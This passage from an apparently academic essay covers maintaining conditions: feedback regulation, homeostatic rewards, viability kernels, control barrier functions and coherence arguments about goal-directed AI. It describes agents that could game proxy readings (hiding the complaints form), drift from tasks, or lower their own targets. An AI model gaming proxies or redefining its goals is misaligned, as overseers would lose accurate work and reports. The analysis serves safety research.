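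The law's weak point is its assumption that one response to two disturbances always gives two results. The thermostat at the start of this section has only two actions, but it copes with open windows, frost and bad doors because more heat is the right response to all of them. The law is still true if "different disturbances" means disturbances that need different responses, but it is then close to a tautology. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls it a very simple theorem with truly profound consequences. It is simple, but its profundity is less clear. It does usefully predict that cleverness cannot make up for a missing response, so an agent that can only send emails cannot stop a leak.

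Counting disturbances is also much harder outside engineering. Several writers have extended ideas about regulation to human affairs, including Geoffrey Vickers, who applied them to maintaining relationships. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, a self-published chapter, calls uses of the law in managing institutions "more art than science". Nobody can list everything that might disturb the wellbeing of 200 households, so nobody can count the disturbances or take the logarithm of that count.

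### Controlling what one perceives

William Powers turned feedback into a general theory of human behaviour in papers collected in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989). He claimed that organisms vary their actions to control what they perceive. A driver in a gusting crosswind turns the wheel left and right unpredictably, and someone who recorded only her hand movements would find no pattern in them. But her view of the lane ahead hardly changes, because she steers to keep it close to an internal reference.

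Feedback regulation suits maintenance well because the reference is inside the agent, so the theory needs no target that sends out signals. It also explains why actions that maintain a condition may have nothing in common apart from their effect. The agent looking after the housing estate might phone an engineer on Monday and introduce two neighbours on Tuesday, and both actions could keep the same reading at its set point.

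An agent that controls its readings does not necessarily control what they measure. A lamp next to a thermostat can hold the reading at 20 while the rest of the room freezes. If the estate agent's reading is the number of complaints, making the complaints form harder to find lowers it as well as repairing the heating does, and costs less. People, at least, often seem to want more than the right perception. A mother who wants her son to be safe would not be content with a convincing fake message from him saying that he is.

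A defender of Powers can reply that she is also controlling the perception that the messages are genuine. That may be right, but if defenders can add a new perception for every counterexample, the theory may rule nothing out. Disturbing one thing at a time makes the claim more testable, because it can show whether the agent is controlling complaints or warmth.

### Rewards with a set point

The designer of a thermostat fixes its responses in advance. A reinforcement learning agent learns its policy by trial and error from rewards, so its designer has to turn the set point into a reward. A *homeostatic reward* penalises the agent when a quantity is too high or too low. In the version that the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed from 2011, an animal's drive is the distance between its internal state and its set points, and whatever reduces the drive is rewarding.

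Suppose a simulated animal has stores of food and water, each with a set point of 10. Let D be the sum of the squared deviations from the set points, and let the reward be the amount by which D falls. With 4 units of food and 9 of water, D is 6² + 1², or 37. Adding two units of food reduces D to 4² + 1², or 17, so the reward is 20. Adding two units of water instead leaves D at 37, because 1 unit too many counts the same as 1 too few, so the reward is zero. Adding three units of water instead of two would raise D to 40, and the reward would be −3.

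The value of food depends on how much the animal already has. Two units are worth 20 when it has 4, 4 when it has 8, and −4 when it has 10. Because the deviations are squared, the larger shortage is usually more urgent, and the animal can learn to switch between eating and drinking without a rule for when to switch. Some researchers expect artificial agents with such rewards to be safer, since they gain nothing from having more than enough.

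### The trap in rewarding improvement

The reward in this example is the drop in D from one step to the next, D(t) − D(t+1). Over T steps without discounting, the rewards add up to

[D(0) − D(1)] + [D(1) − D(2)] + … + [D(T−1) − D(T)] = D(0) − D(T).

Each intermediate value of D is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. D(0) is fixed before the agent acts, so the agent can affect the total only through the end state. An animal that goes from D = 37 to D = 0 in the first week of a year and stays there gets the same total, 37, as one that stays at 37 for 51 weeks and recovers in the last. The designer wanted a maintained condition but specified an end-state goal with a date, as if asking a planner for households that are well on 31 December.

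An agent cannot gain net reward by starving itself and then eating, because the reward it loses while starving equals the reward it gains by eating. If the designer rewarded drops in D without penalising rises, the agent could keep gaining reward by repeating that cycle forever.

Discounting breaks the cancellation. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total is

D(0) − (1 − γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + … + γ^(T−2) D(T−1)] − γ^(T−1) D(T).

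Each D between the start and the end now has a negative weight, so any deviation along the way reduces the total reward. With γ = 0.9, an animal that recovers at once still gets 37, but one that waits ten steps before recovering gets only about 12.9. Over an infinite history, as long as D stays bounded, the total is D(0) minus a weighted average of all later values of D, so the agent does best by keeping that average low.

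This helps more in longer tasks. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps, the final D carries about 91% of the weight and the nine values before it share the remaining 9%, so the agent can still neglect itself for most of the task and lose little reward. Over a thousand steps, the final D hardly matters. The trap returns if the designer also discounts inside the reward, using D(t) − γD(t+1), because the terms cancel again and the total is D(0) − γ^T D(T). Over an endless history with bounded D, this total approaches D(0) whatever the agent does, so the agent can learn nothing from the reward.

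A simpler reward is −D at each step, where D measures deviation from the set point. This penalises deviation with or without discounting. But because the reward is never positive, an agent that can end the task early may do better by ending it than by continuing away from the set point. The designer therefore has to penalise early stopping at least as much as the deviations it would avoid.

### Proposals for regulated AI agents

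*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of how artificial agents might monitor and regulate their internal states, uses this simpler kind of reward. The agent tracks internal variables such as its energy, temperature or motor strain, each of which has an acceptable range instead of a single set point. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus λ times a penalty for being outside those ranges, where λ is a number the designer chooses. Unlike the sum of squares, the penalty can be asymmetric, so a motor 10 degrees too hot can be penalized more than one 10 degrees too cold.

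Candia-Rivera suggests that this may ensure that success at the task cannot make up for severe internal instability, but subtraction alone does not ensure it. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent can either rest, with a penalty of 17 and no task reward, or work, with a penalty of 37 and a task reward of 30. Resting gives −17 and working gives −7, so the agent chooses to work. To prevent this, the designer needs a limit that applies regardless of task reward, or a penalty that grows faster than any available task reward.

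In the same framework, the internal variables also affect how randomly the agent acts. When they get worse, the agent can become more cautious, or it can explore more, as a hungry animal might. These responses are opposites, but both are biologically plausible, and the designer has to choose between them. Candia-Rivera presents the framework as a testable path towards self-regulating agents, so the paper is mainly a proposal for future experiments.

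The proposal with test results, Tiwari's (2025) *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, regulates the agent's learning by adding three internal signals to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. "Stress" builds up when outcomes are worse than expected, and it speeds up learning. "Curiosity" measures how badly the agent predicts what happens next, and when it falls below a set level, the agent acts more randomly. "Confidence" rises when the agent's estimates of future reward are stable, and it makes each policy change smaller. Tiwari defines a "homeostatic deficit" as half the squared distance between the three signals and their set points.

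One test was itself a maintenance task. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright, and gets a reward for each step it succeeds. After 500 episodes, Tiwari roughly tripled gravity and doubled the mass of the pole. The three-signal agent recovered in 45 episodes, while ordinary PPO never recovered. In a maze with a single reward, the three-signal agent succeeded 88.7% of the time, against 12.4% for PPO and 55.2% for PPO with a novelty bonus. These are averages over five runs.

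However, the results are weak evidence for set points. By the time gravity changed, PPO's learning rate had decayed almost to zero, so it could hardly have adapted to anything. The new agent's learning rate went up about sixfold, and a version without that increase failed the CartPole test too. PPO with a learning rate that never decayed would have been a fairer comparison. Stress did not return to a set point after the agent recovered. It stayed at around 4, which by Tiwari's formula keeps the learning rate close to its maximum. The test supports learning faster after a surprise, which doesn't require homeostasis. Tiwari reports no results for a planned third test, in which the rewards for two keys swap, and only suggests how the method might apply to language models.

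Wang and colleagues want to regulate how closely an agent keeps to its task. A language-model agent works from its *context*, the text containing its instructions and every result, error message and note added since. As this text grows, the instructions make up a smaller share of it, and the agent may drift from its task. In one of their examples, an agent assigned to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models ends up comparing prompts, after a series of steps that each looked reasonable.

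Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called "goal homeostasis", which has two loops. In the fast loop, the software around the model puts the original instructions back into the context every 20 to 50 steps, along with lists of finished work, remaining work and requirements that are currently broken. A monitor also checks for drift, for instance by flagging a search query that differs too much from the original question. The slow loop starts when the same requirements stay broken through several checks, and it either reformulates the goal or asks a human. Wang and colleagues say existing systems mostly lack this slow loop. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether the two loops would keep an agent on task better than current methods.

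The proposal is interesting partly because most of the tasks it covers have an end. An agent that writes a program is finished when the program works, but for hundreds of steps before that it has to keep working on the right program. Reaching a distant end state therefore involves maintaining a condition along the way, and an agent that is poor at this may fail at ordinary long tasks.

Only part of the remedy is feedback by the paper's own definition. The monitor responds to an error, but the reminder arrives every 20 steps whether or not the agent has drifted. The monitor also has the same weakness as the complaints form. It can miss an agent whose queries closely resemble the question but make no progress on it, and it can flag an agent that follows a useful lead into a field with a different vocabulary.

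The slow loop carries a larger risk because it can change the target. An agent that keeps failing to heat the flats to 20 degrees could remove the error by deciding that 16 is warm enough, whereas an animal cannot change the body temperature it needs to survive. Wang and colleagues anticipate a similar problem in research agents, and require evidence and explicit confirmation before such an agent adopts a revised question.

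## Planning to keep a condition true

A feedback regulator corrects the current error without checking whether it will be able to correct the next one. A planning agent can check this before it acts. Suppose a village gets its water from a tank. At each step the operator pumps in either 3 units of water or none, and the villagers then take 1, 2 or 3 units. The operator can read the level but cannot predict the demand, and wants the level to be between 1 and 5 at the end of every step.

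A list of pump settings written in advance cannot guarantee an acceptable level for even three steps. The villagers may take anything from 3 to 9 units in that time, so for any list, the final level could be any of seven values, only five of which are acceptable. The operator can guarantee an acceptable level indefinitely by following a policy of pumping when the level is 3 or lower and not pumping when it is 4 or 5. This policy needs only five entries for any number of steps, whereas a plan with a separate branch for every sequence of demands would need 59,049 branches to cover ten steps.

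The policy also doesn't need to change over time. Bertsekas (1972) proved in *Infinite Time Reachability* that if a feedback rule that changes over time can keep a system in a region forever, then a fixed rule can too.

### Acceptable states that the agent cannot keep

A car travelling at 100 km/h five metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but nothing the driver does will prevent the crash. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a less obvious case in which the agent can avoid failure at the next step but is bound to fail at a later one. So an agent that only checks whether its next state is acceptable can end up in a state from which failure is unavoidable.

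The *maintainable set* contains the states from which some policy can keep the condition true whatever disturbances occur. As *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) explains, this set is called the maximal controlled invariant set in control theory, the viability kernel in viability theory, and the winning region in a safety game, where the environment plays against the agent.

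The standard algorithm starts with all acceptable states and removes the ones that the agent cannot keep. Let K₀ be the set of acceptable states. In each round,

Kₙ₊₁ = the states in Kₙ with an action for which every possible next state is in Kₙ.

The algorithm stops when a round removes nothing.

Now suppose the tank overflows above level 4, so the acceptable levels are 1 to 4. The table shows where each action can lead and which action is safe for one step under each set of acceptable levels.

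| Level | Next level with pump on | Next level with pump off | Safe if 1–4 is acceptable | Safe if 1–5 is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | On | On |
| 2 | 2, 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 | On | On |
| 3 | 3, 4 or 5 | 0, 1 or 2 | Neither | On |
| 4 | 4, 5 or 6 | 1, 2 or 3 | Off | Off |
| 5 | 5, 6 or 7 | 2, 3 or 4 | Not acceptable | Off |

With levels 1 to 4, the first round removes level 3, where the tank overflows if the operator pumps and demand is low, and runs dry if the operator doesn't pump and demand is high. The second round removes levels 1, 2 and 4, because the only safe action at each can lead to level 3, so the maintainable set is empty. For example, if the tank is at level 4 and the villagers take 1 unit while the pump is off, the level drops to 3, and the operator can no longer guarantee that the tank won't overflow or run dry at the next step.

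*Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) explains that the states left after k rounds are those from which the agent can stay in acceptable states for at least k steps. Here the villagers can force a failure from level 3 in one step and from the other levels in two. The paper also explains why there is a single largest maintainable set. If the agent can stay inside either of two sets, it can stay inside their union, so combining all such sets gives the largest one.

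If the maintainable set is empty, the operator cannot guarantee that the level will stay acceptable, but failure need not be imminent. If the three demands are equally likely, the best policy starting from level 1, 2 or 4 lasts 12 steps on average before the level becomes unacceptable.

### Tolerance

With levels 1 to 5, every level has a safe action whose possible results are all between 1 and 5. The first round therefore removes no levels, and the maintainable set is the whole band.

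A slightly stricter standard, with four levels in the band instead of five, makes the operator's job impossible. Pumping can raise the level by up to 2, so it is safe only if the level is at least 2 below the top. Not pumping can lower the level by up to 3, so it is safe only from level 4 upwards. At level 3 the operator must therefore pump, which is safe only if the top is at least 5.

The operator could also manage with a narrower band under easier conditions. If demand were never 3, four levels would be enough. Three would be enough if the pump could add 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, or if the operator with the original pump learned each step's demand before choosing. The tolerance a maintained condition needs therefore depends on how varied the agent's actions are and how well it can forecast. Of these improvements, only the more flexible pump and advance knowledge of demand together would let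 a policy guarantee exactly level 3.

The algorithm treats every unacceptable state alike. Bertsekas points out that penalising small and large deviations equally may be undesirable. For example, a tank that overflows by a cupful counts the same as one that floods the village, and a designer who cares about the difference has to add a score for the size of the overflow.

### Restoring a condition when disturbances pause

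The tank's operator has to succeed whatever the villagers do, but that requirement is too strict for many jobs. Baral, Eiter and colleagues (2008), in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, give the example of a customer service agent that has to keep an inbox empty. If customers write faster than the agent can reply, the inbox may never be empty again, and then even the restoring formula, G F φ, is false. It is also false if the agent never replies. The formula describes histories without recording who caused each change, so it cannot distinguish an overwhelmed agent from one that isn't trying.

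Baral and colleagues propose *k-maintainability* instead. An agent k-maintains a condition if, from every state that its policy and outside events can lead to, the policy makes the condition true within k steps, provided nothing interferes during those steps. If something interferes, the agent has another k steps from the new state. *Maintainability* (Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland, 2000) had introduced the idea as a weaker alternative to stability, which requires the system to keep returning to the desired states whatever the environment does.

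The main example has two buffers. Outside events add objects to the first buffer, and the agent moves them to the second, where it removes them by processing them. If each buffer holds at most three objects and both are full, the agent needs three steps to clear the second buffer and three more to empty the first into it. The agent can therefore always empty the first buffer within six steps if no new objects arrive in that time, but a steady stream of new objects could prevent it from ever doing so.

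The choice of policy affects how long a pause the agent needs. In an experiment with buffers that could hold ten objects each and started with one, Baral and colleagues found that the agent needed at least 21 quiet steps to guarantee emptying both buffers. Emptying two full buffers takes 30 steps, because each object in the first buffer needs two actions and each object in the second needs one. But an agent that always clears the second buffer before moving anything into it never has more than one object there. Its worst case is ten objects in the first buffer and one in the second, which takes 21 steps.

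A pause does not always help. If the water tank is too full, only the villagers can lower the level, so the tank stays too full if they stop taking water. Baral and colleagues note that a condition can fail to be k-maintainable for this reason even when the system reliably returns to it with the environment's help.

### Finding a k-maintaining policy

When any finite k will do, the algorithm for finding a policy works backwards from the desired states to find every state from which the agent can reach them by its own actions, whatever the results of those actions. It then removes each state from which an outside event could lead outside this set, and each state from which every action could lead outside it, and repeats until nothing changes. If all the starting states remain, it builds a policy that always moves closer to a desired state. For a fixed k, it also counts the steps the agent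 needs from each state and rejects states that need more than k.

Baral and colleagues first wrote the problem as a set of logical formulas. Deciding whether such formulas can all be true together is generally very hard, but they noticed that their formulas were essentially Horn formulas, a restricted type for which a computer can decide this in linear time.

If the input lists every state, the algorithm takes time proportional to k times the size of the input. The problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives a polynomial bound for a related task, checking the abilities of BDI agents that restore lapsed conditions.

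The problem is much harder if the input describes states by variables. Deciding whether a k-maintaining policy exists is then EXP-complete, so any method needs exponential time in the worst case. For example, an estate of 200 households, each either well or unwell, has 2²⁰⁰ states, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Outside events cause much of the difficulty. The problem is just as hard when k is 1, there is only one kind of outside event, and each action has only one possible result.

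The definition does not count outside interference against an agent, so an agent can satisfy it even when the condition rarely holds. For example, an agent can k-maintain an empty inbox and still have a full one every day if customers never go k steps without sending a message. Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore needs to know how often pauses of that length occur. Saribatur, Baral and Eiter later used the same idea in *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments* to check whether existing policies can maintain their main goal when given a respite.

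### Continuous quantities and one inequality

A real tank's level varies continuously, so it has infinitely many possible states, which makes the maintainable set harder to compute. The algorithm must stop when there are finitely many states, because every round except the last removes at least one. With infinitely many, it may run forever, which *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) reports is a difficulty even for linear systems. Stopping early is risky because the remaining set can still contain states from which the agent cannot keep the condition true.

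Even infinitely many rounds may not remove every state from which the agent eventually fails. For example, an agent might choose a battery once, of any finite size, and never be able to recharge it. For any number of steps, some battery lasts that long, so no round removes the starting state, even though every battery eventually runs out. Bertsekas showed that failures of this general kind can happen, and gave a condition on the available states and actions that rules them out. Every system with finitely many states and actions satisfies this condition.

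One way around the problem is to accept a smaller set. *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) describes a method for linear systems that finds a set the agent could stay inside if every state were acceptable, then shrinks it until it contains only acceptable states. The agent can remain in acceptable states if it starts anywhere in the resulting set, but the set may leave out other starting states from which it could also do so.

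The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory to study when a system can stay within its constraints. In this theory, the maintainable set is called the viability kernel. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) applies the theory to ecosystems, where the kernel is the set of starting states from which a manager can keep the ecosystem acceptable forever. A fish stock outside the kernel may be large today, but none of the fishing policies under consideration will keep it large.

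A *control barrier function* avoids computing the whole kernel. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside a region of acceptable states, zero on its edge and negative outside. At every moment the agent must choose an action that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (More general versions replace αh with another increasing function of h.) The inequality allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as the agent approaches the edge. It implies that h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative if h(0) isn't. So an agent that starts inside the region stays there. Control theorists call such a region *forward invariant*, and *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) simply defines a safe set as one with this property.

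According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), earlier conditions were stronger than necessary because they kept h from falling below any level it had reached, not just below the edge of the safe set. A tank at level 4 could never fall to 3, even if 3 was acceptable.

Now suppose that the operator can set the pump to any rate p, in units per hour, and that demand is at most 3. To keep the level x at 1 or more, let h = x − 1 and α = 1. The inequality becomes p − 3 ≥ −(x − 1), or p ≥ 4 − x. At level 4 the pump can be off, at level 2 it has to add at least 2 units an hour, and at level 1 at least 3. To save electricity, a controller can run the pump only as fast as the inequality requires, leaving it off whenever the level is 4 or more.

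The agent may be unable to satisfy the inequality. If the pump can add only 2.5 units an hour, no setting satisfies it at level 1, so this h does not work. Finding an h that works takes much of the effort that would otherwise go into computing the maintainable set.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the tank has an unknown leak of half a unit an hour, and the controller sets p = 4 − x while demand is 3, the level settles at 0.5 instead of staying above 1. A proportional thermostat has the same sort of offset. Settling at 0.5 also requires the pump to run at 3.5. If its limit is 3, the level keeps falling until the tank is empty. The designer can allow for surprises by assuming a higher demand than is likely, but then the pump will sometimes run when it isn't needed.

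Viability kernels are also hard to compute for systems with many quantities. Many methods divide each quantity into small intervals and check every combination. With 100 intervals per quantity, two quantities give 10,000 combinations and ten give 10²⁰. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), such a computation may count unsafe states as safe, however fine the intervals are. The paper's method avoids this by erring only on the side of caution, but it still uses a grid of intervals.

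All of these methods also assume that the agent knows what state it is in. Bertsekas states this explicitly, and also assumes that the set of possible disturbances is given. For a tank, a gauge tells the agent the state well enough. But the guarantee covers only what the agent can measure, so it doesn't extend to a condition like whether the residents of an estate are lonely, which no gauge measures.

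### Learning which states the agent can keep

Recent work tries to learn maintainable sets when computing them in full would take too much computation or the agent has no exact model. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rounds as the tank calculation. For each k in turn, its method learns to answer yes or no to whether a state has a safe continuation of k steps, building on the answer from the previous round. The paper proves that the exact sets of such states shrink to the largest maintainable set as k grows. A model trained on recorded data can only approximate those sets, and the approximation is presumably worst in situations that the data rarely cover.

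*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a small set of states where a known controller is safe, and trains a policy to bring a vehicle back there within a time limit. Every state from which the vehicle gets back safely is then maintainable. With a limit of 3 seconds and a simple vehicle model moving at 5 m/s, the learned set covered 98.18% of the grid points that a numerical reference method classed as safe. This result is encouraging, but it covers only position and heading at one speed. Learning is most useful for problems too large for the reference method, where this comparison can't be made.

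*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* uses the maintainable set to correct controllers after a check has found a failure. Changing the action just before the failure may not help, because the system may have been in a lost state for some time. The repair has to go back to a point where safety was still possible. The paper counts safety as possible only if the limited list of actions available to its repairs can achieve it, so a state it counts as lost might be recoverable with some other action.

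An agent that learns by trial and error faces a harder version of the problem, because it may not discover that a state is lost until it fails from there. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method meant to reduce failures during training by steering the agent toward states from which it can avoid failure with high probability over a limited number of steps. This is weaker than a permanent guarantee, but more realistic for an agent that is still learning how its world works. By this standard the four-level tank is not hopeless, since an operator who needs it to work for only a step or two has a reasonable chance.

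### Three ways to score the same choice

The maintainable set separates states with a guarantee from states without one, but it does not rank policies when no policy provides a guarantee or when several do. Designers usually rank them by reward, although Baral and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to express goals such as k-maintainability with reward functions.

Suppose a boiler has broken down and a block of flats is cold. The agent in charge has three options today. It can bring in portable heaters with one day's fuel, after which the flats stay cold for good. It can patch the boiler, which gives one cold day followed by four warm ones, over and over. Or it can replace the boiler, which leaves the flats cold for 20 days and then warm for good.

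One scoring rule gives a reward of 1 on the first warm day, discounted by a factor γ for each day of delay, and then ends the task. Another gives 1 for every warm day, with the same discounting. The last averages the reward per day over the long run, without discounting.

| Option | Arrival, γ = 0.9 | Every day, γ = 0.9 | Every day, γ = 0.99 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters | **0.90** | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0 |
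| Patch | 0.81 | **6.80** | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| Replace | 0.11 | 1.09 | **81.0** | **1** |

With discounting, the arrival rule favours the heaters, because they produce a warm day soonest and nothing after that day counts. Without discounting, it gives all three options a score of 1. The rule suits a task like delivering a parcel, but here it rewards the agent for reaching one warm day quickly, even if the residents are cold afterwards.

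An agent that maximises discounted daily reward will patch the block's boiler if its designer sets γ to 0.9 and replace it if γ is 0.99. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.989, where a warm day two months from now is worth about half as much as one today.

The long-run average favours the replacement whatever the delay. Even if replacing the boiler took 20 years, the average would still be 1, because a finite period doesn't affect an average over infinite time. An agent that maximises this average can therefore delay maintenance for any finite time without lowering its score. The average also ignores how the cold days are spread out. One cold day in every five and 73 cold days in a row each year both give an average of 0.8.

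Long-run average reward also fails to distinguish between policies when all of them eventually lead to permanent failure. Suppose the four-level tank is ruined the first time it runs dry or overflows, and the three demands are equally likely. Every policy then fails eventually, so each has a long-run average of zero. Discounted reward still distinguishes between them. At level 3, leaving the pump off is better than turning it on, because if the tank survives the step it ends up at level 1 or 2, whereas with the pump on it may still be at level 3.

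All of these rules allow a lapse if the reward is large enough. To forbid lapses, a designer can first compute the maintainable set, then use the reward only to choose among actions that keep the system inside it. With levels 1 to 5, the tank's operator has only one such action at each level, so there is nothing to optimise. With levels 1 to 6, pumping and not pumping are both safe at level 4, and the operator can choose whichever is cheaper that day.

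## The claim that every purposeful agent is goal-directed

Someone who watches the water tank's operator could say that the operator follows a rule about when to pump, or that the operator maximises a score that drops whenever the level is unacceptable. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, a description of the latter sort will fit every sufficiently capable agent, whatever its designers intended. If that is right, an agent that maintains a condition is one more outcome optimiser, and the warnings about long-term plans for slightly wrong goals apply to it as well. The argument goes as follows:

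1. Capable agents avoid dominated choices.
2. An agent that avoids dominated choices acts as if it maximises expected utility.
3. An agent that acts as if it maximises expected utility is goal-directed.
4. So capable agents are goal-directed.

A choice is *dominated* if the agent could have made another choice that is better in some respect it cares about and no worse in any other. "Goal-directed" here means choosing based on expected outcomes, because the warnings depend on that meaning.

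### How far capable agents avoid waste

The standard example of a dominated choice involves circular preferences. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. If it had an apple, it would pay a little to swap it for a quince, a little to swap the quince for a pear, and a little to swap the pear for an apple. It would then have an apple again, but less money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

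An agent with this weakness will not necessarily get rid of it. AI Impacts lists roughly what that would take: the agent must be able to detect the problem, the likely losses must be large enough to bother with, the prospect of loss must motivate it to become consistent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. Humans often fall short. Grace mentions the Allais paradox, in which many people's attraction to certainty leads them to make a pair of choices that no utility function over the prizes can fit. This inconsistency has persisted through hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

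Consistency also takes resources. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that exact expected utility maximisation is intractable, and cites the philosopher Adam Bales's point that behaving like a maximiser can take a lot of resources and bring limited benefits. An agent that thinks for an hour to avoid losing a penny is not obviously more capable than one that accepts the loss.

The premise is more believable if it covers only waste that is expensive and easy to spot. A competent agent managing a housing estate would not pay one contractor to install a heater every Monday and another to remove it every Friday.

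### Avoiding dominated choices without a utility function

Writers who claim that an agent that avoids dominated choices must maximise expected utility usually say that "coherence theorems" prove it. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems they cite proves this.

The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options with known probabilities of various outcomes. An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

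- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes both with the same chance of Z.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then X with a small enough chance of Z is still better than Y, and Z with a small enough chance of X is still worse.

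The theorem is not about dominated choices, and neither are the similar theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it implies that a policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

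The claim therefore depends largely on whether the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose the agent in charge of the estate can repair the playground or start a lunch club for older residents, and has no preference between them. If it is indifferent, adding £1 to the playground's budget will make it prefer the playground. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. An agent that cares about a whole community could well have such gaps, because there is no obvious way to decide how much company for a pensioner is worth as much as a safe place for one child to play.

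Gaps can expose an agent to a money pump. Let A be the playground repair, A− the same repair with £50 wasted, and B the lunch club. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. Starting with A, it may swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it worse off than if it had kept A. But its preferences don't require it to make either swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has swapped A for B refuses A− and keeps B.

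He proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. If it doesn't know which trades are coming, it may lose only because it lacked information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* credits Petersen with a formal choice rule, published in 2023, that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

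The policy requires memory. Two agents with identical preferences and options can choose differently because they turned down different options in the past, and an agent that runs for a long time has many rejected options to remember. This is a drawback, but it seems a small one for a capable system.

Shah objected that coherence theorems plainly do exist, and gave one in the comments on Thornley's post. Suppose an agent assigns to each pair of possible worlds the amount it would pay to move from one to the other. If the agent can't be money-pumped, and it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. Thornley replied that this rules out circular preferences but does not produce a utility function. Shah also pointed out that his theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has an exact price for every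 move. He accepted that no coherence theorems exist in Thornley's sense of the term, though he found that sense odd. They still disagreed about whether people had been making a major error. The later post *Let's look for coherence theorems* makes the underlying claim more precise and proves that it is false in general.

An agent can also be sensible without satisfying the independence axiom. *On the Independence Axiom* explains that such an agent can still rank its options and choose consistently, without having to maximise expected utility. Planners that maintain a condition often rank options by their worst possible outcome, which violates the axiom.

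For example, suppose a planner prefers the option with the shorter worst-case lapse, and breaks ties by the shorter average lapse. It prefers a certain lapse of 2 hours to an even chance of no lapse or a 3-hour lapse, because the gamble's worst case is longer. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance of a storm that causes a 48-hour lapse whatever the planner does. The worst case is now 48 hours for both options, so the planner compares averages and picks the gamble, which averages 1.5 hours if the storm misses. An expected utility maximiser could not switch like this, because the storm affects both options' expected utility in the same way and cannot reverse their order. In any single choice, though, the planner avoids dominated options, because an option that dominates another has a lower average lapse and a worst case that is no longer.

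The planner can lose out over a series of choices. If the storm misses before the gamble is resolved, the planner would pay a small fee to switch to the certain 2 hours, when it would have done better to choose them at the start. It can avoid the fee by sticking to its original plan, much as Thornley's agent avoids the money pump by remembering what it turned down.

Maximising expected utility does not guarantee that an agent avoids dominated choices. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) reports that under Savage's axioms, dominated acts usually tie with some of the acts that dominate them. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) traces such ties to events that have a positive probability but consist of infinitely many cases, each with probability zero. For example, suppose a positive whole number is drawn, each number has probability zero, and one option pays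 1/n pounds more than its rival if the number is n. The first option always pays more, but the number has probability zero of being 1,000 or less, so the expected gain is less than a thousandth of a pound. The same reasoning with bigger numbers shows that the expected gain is smaller than any positive amount. It is therefore zero, and the maximiser may take the worse option. Real agents probably never face a draw like this, but it is a problem for the claim that maximising expected utility and avoiding dominated choices are the same thing.

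### A utility function for every twitch

Even if an agent does act as a maximiser of expected utility, it may not have goals. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives a recipe that turns any policy into a perfect maximiser. Let h be the history so far and a the next action. Then set

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step, and any policy that acts differently earns less. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind, because the function assigns 1 to each twitch. An agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" also maximises such a function.

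Such agents can be intelligent. Shah imagines one that can predict how the world will develop and work out how to change it, but whose actions do not depend on this knowledge. He agrees that nobody would build it, but that objection relies on facts about the people who build AI systems. The original argument was supposed to need only the fact that the agent is capable.

The recipe also weakens the warning about slightly wrong goals. A utility function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others is slightly wrong, but harmlessly so, if it gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The dangerous mistakes are about broad concepts, such as what people value about their lives, and they can do damage only if the agent is pursuing something like a goal.

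### When the description earns its keep

The function in Shah's recipe cannot predict anything, because writing it down requires already knowing everything the robot would do.

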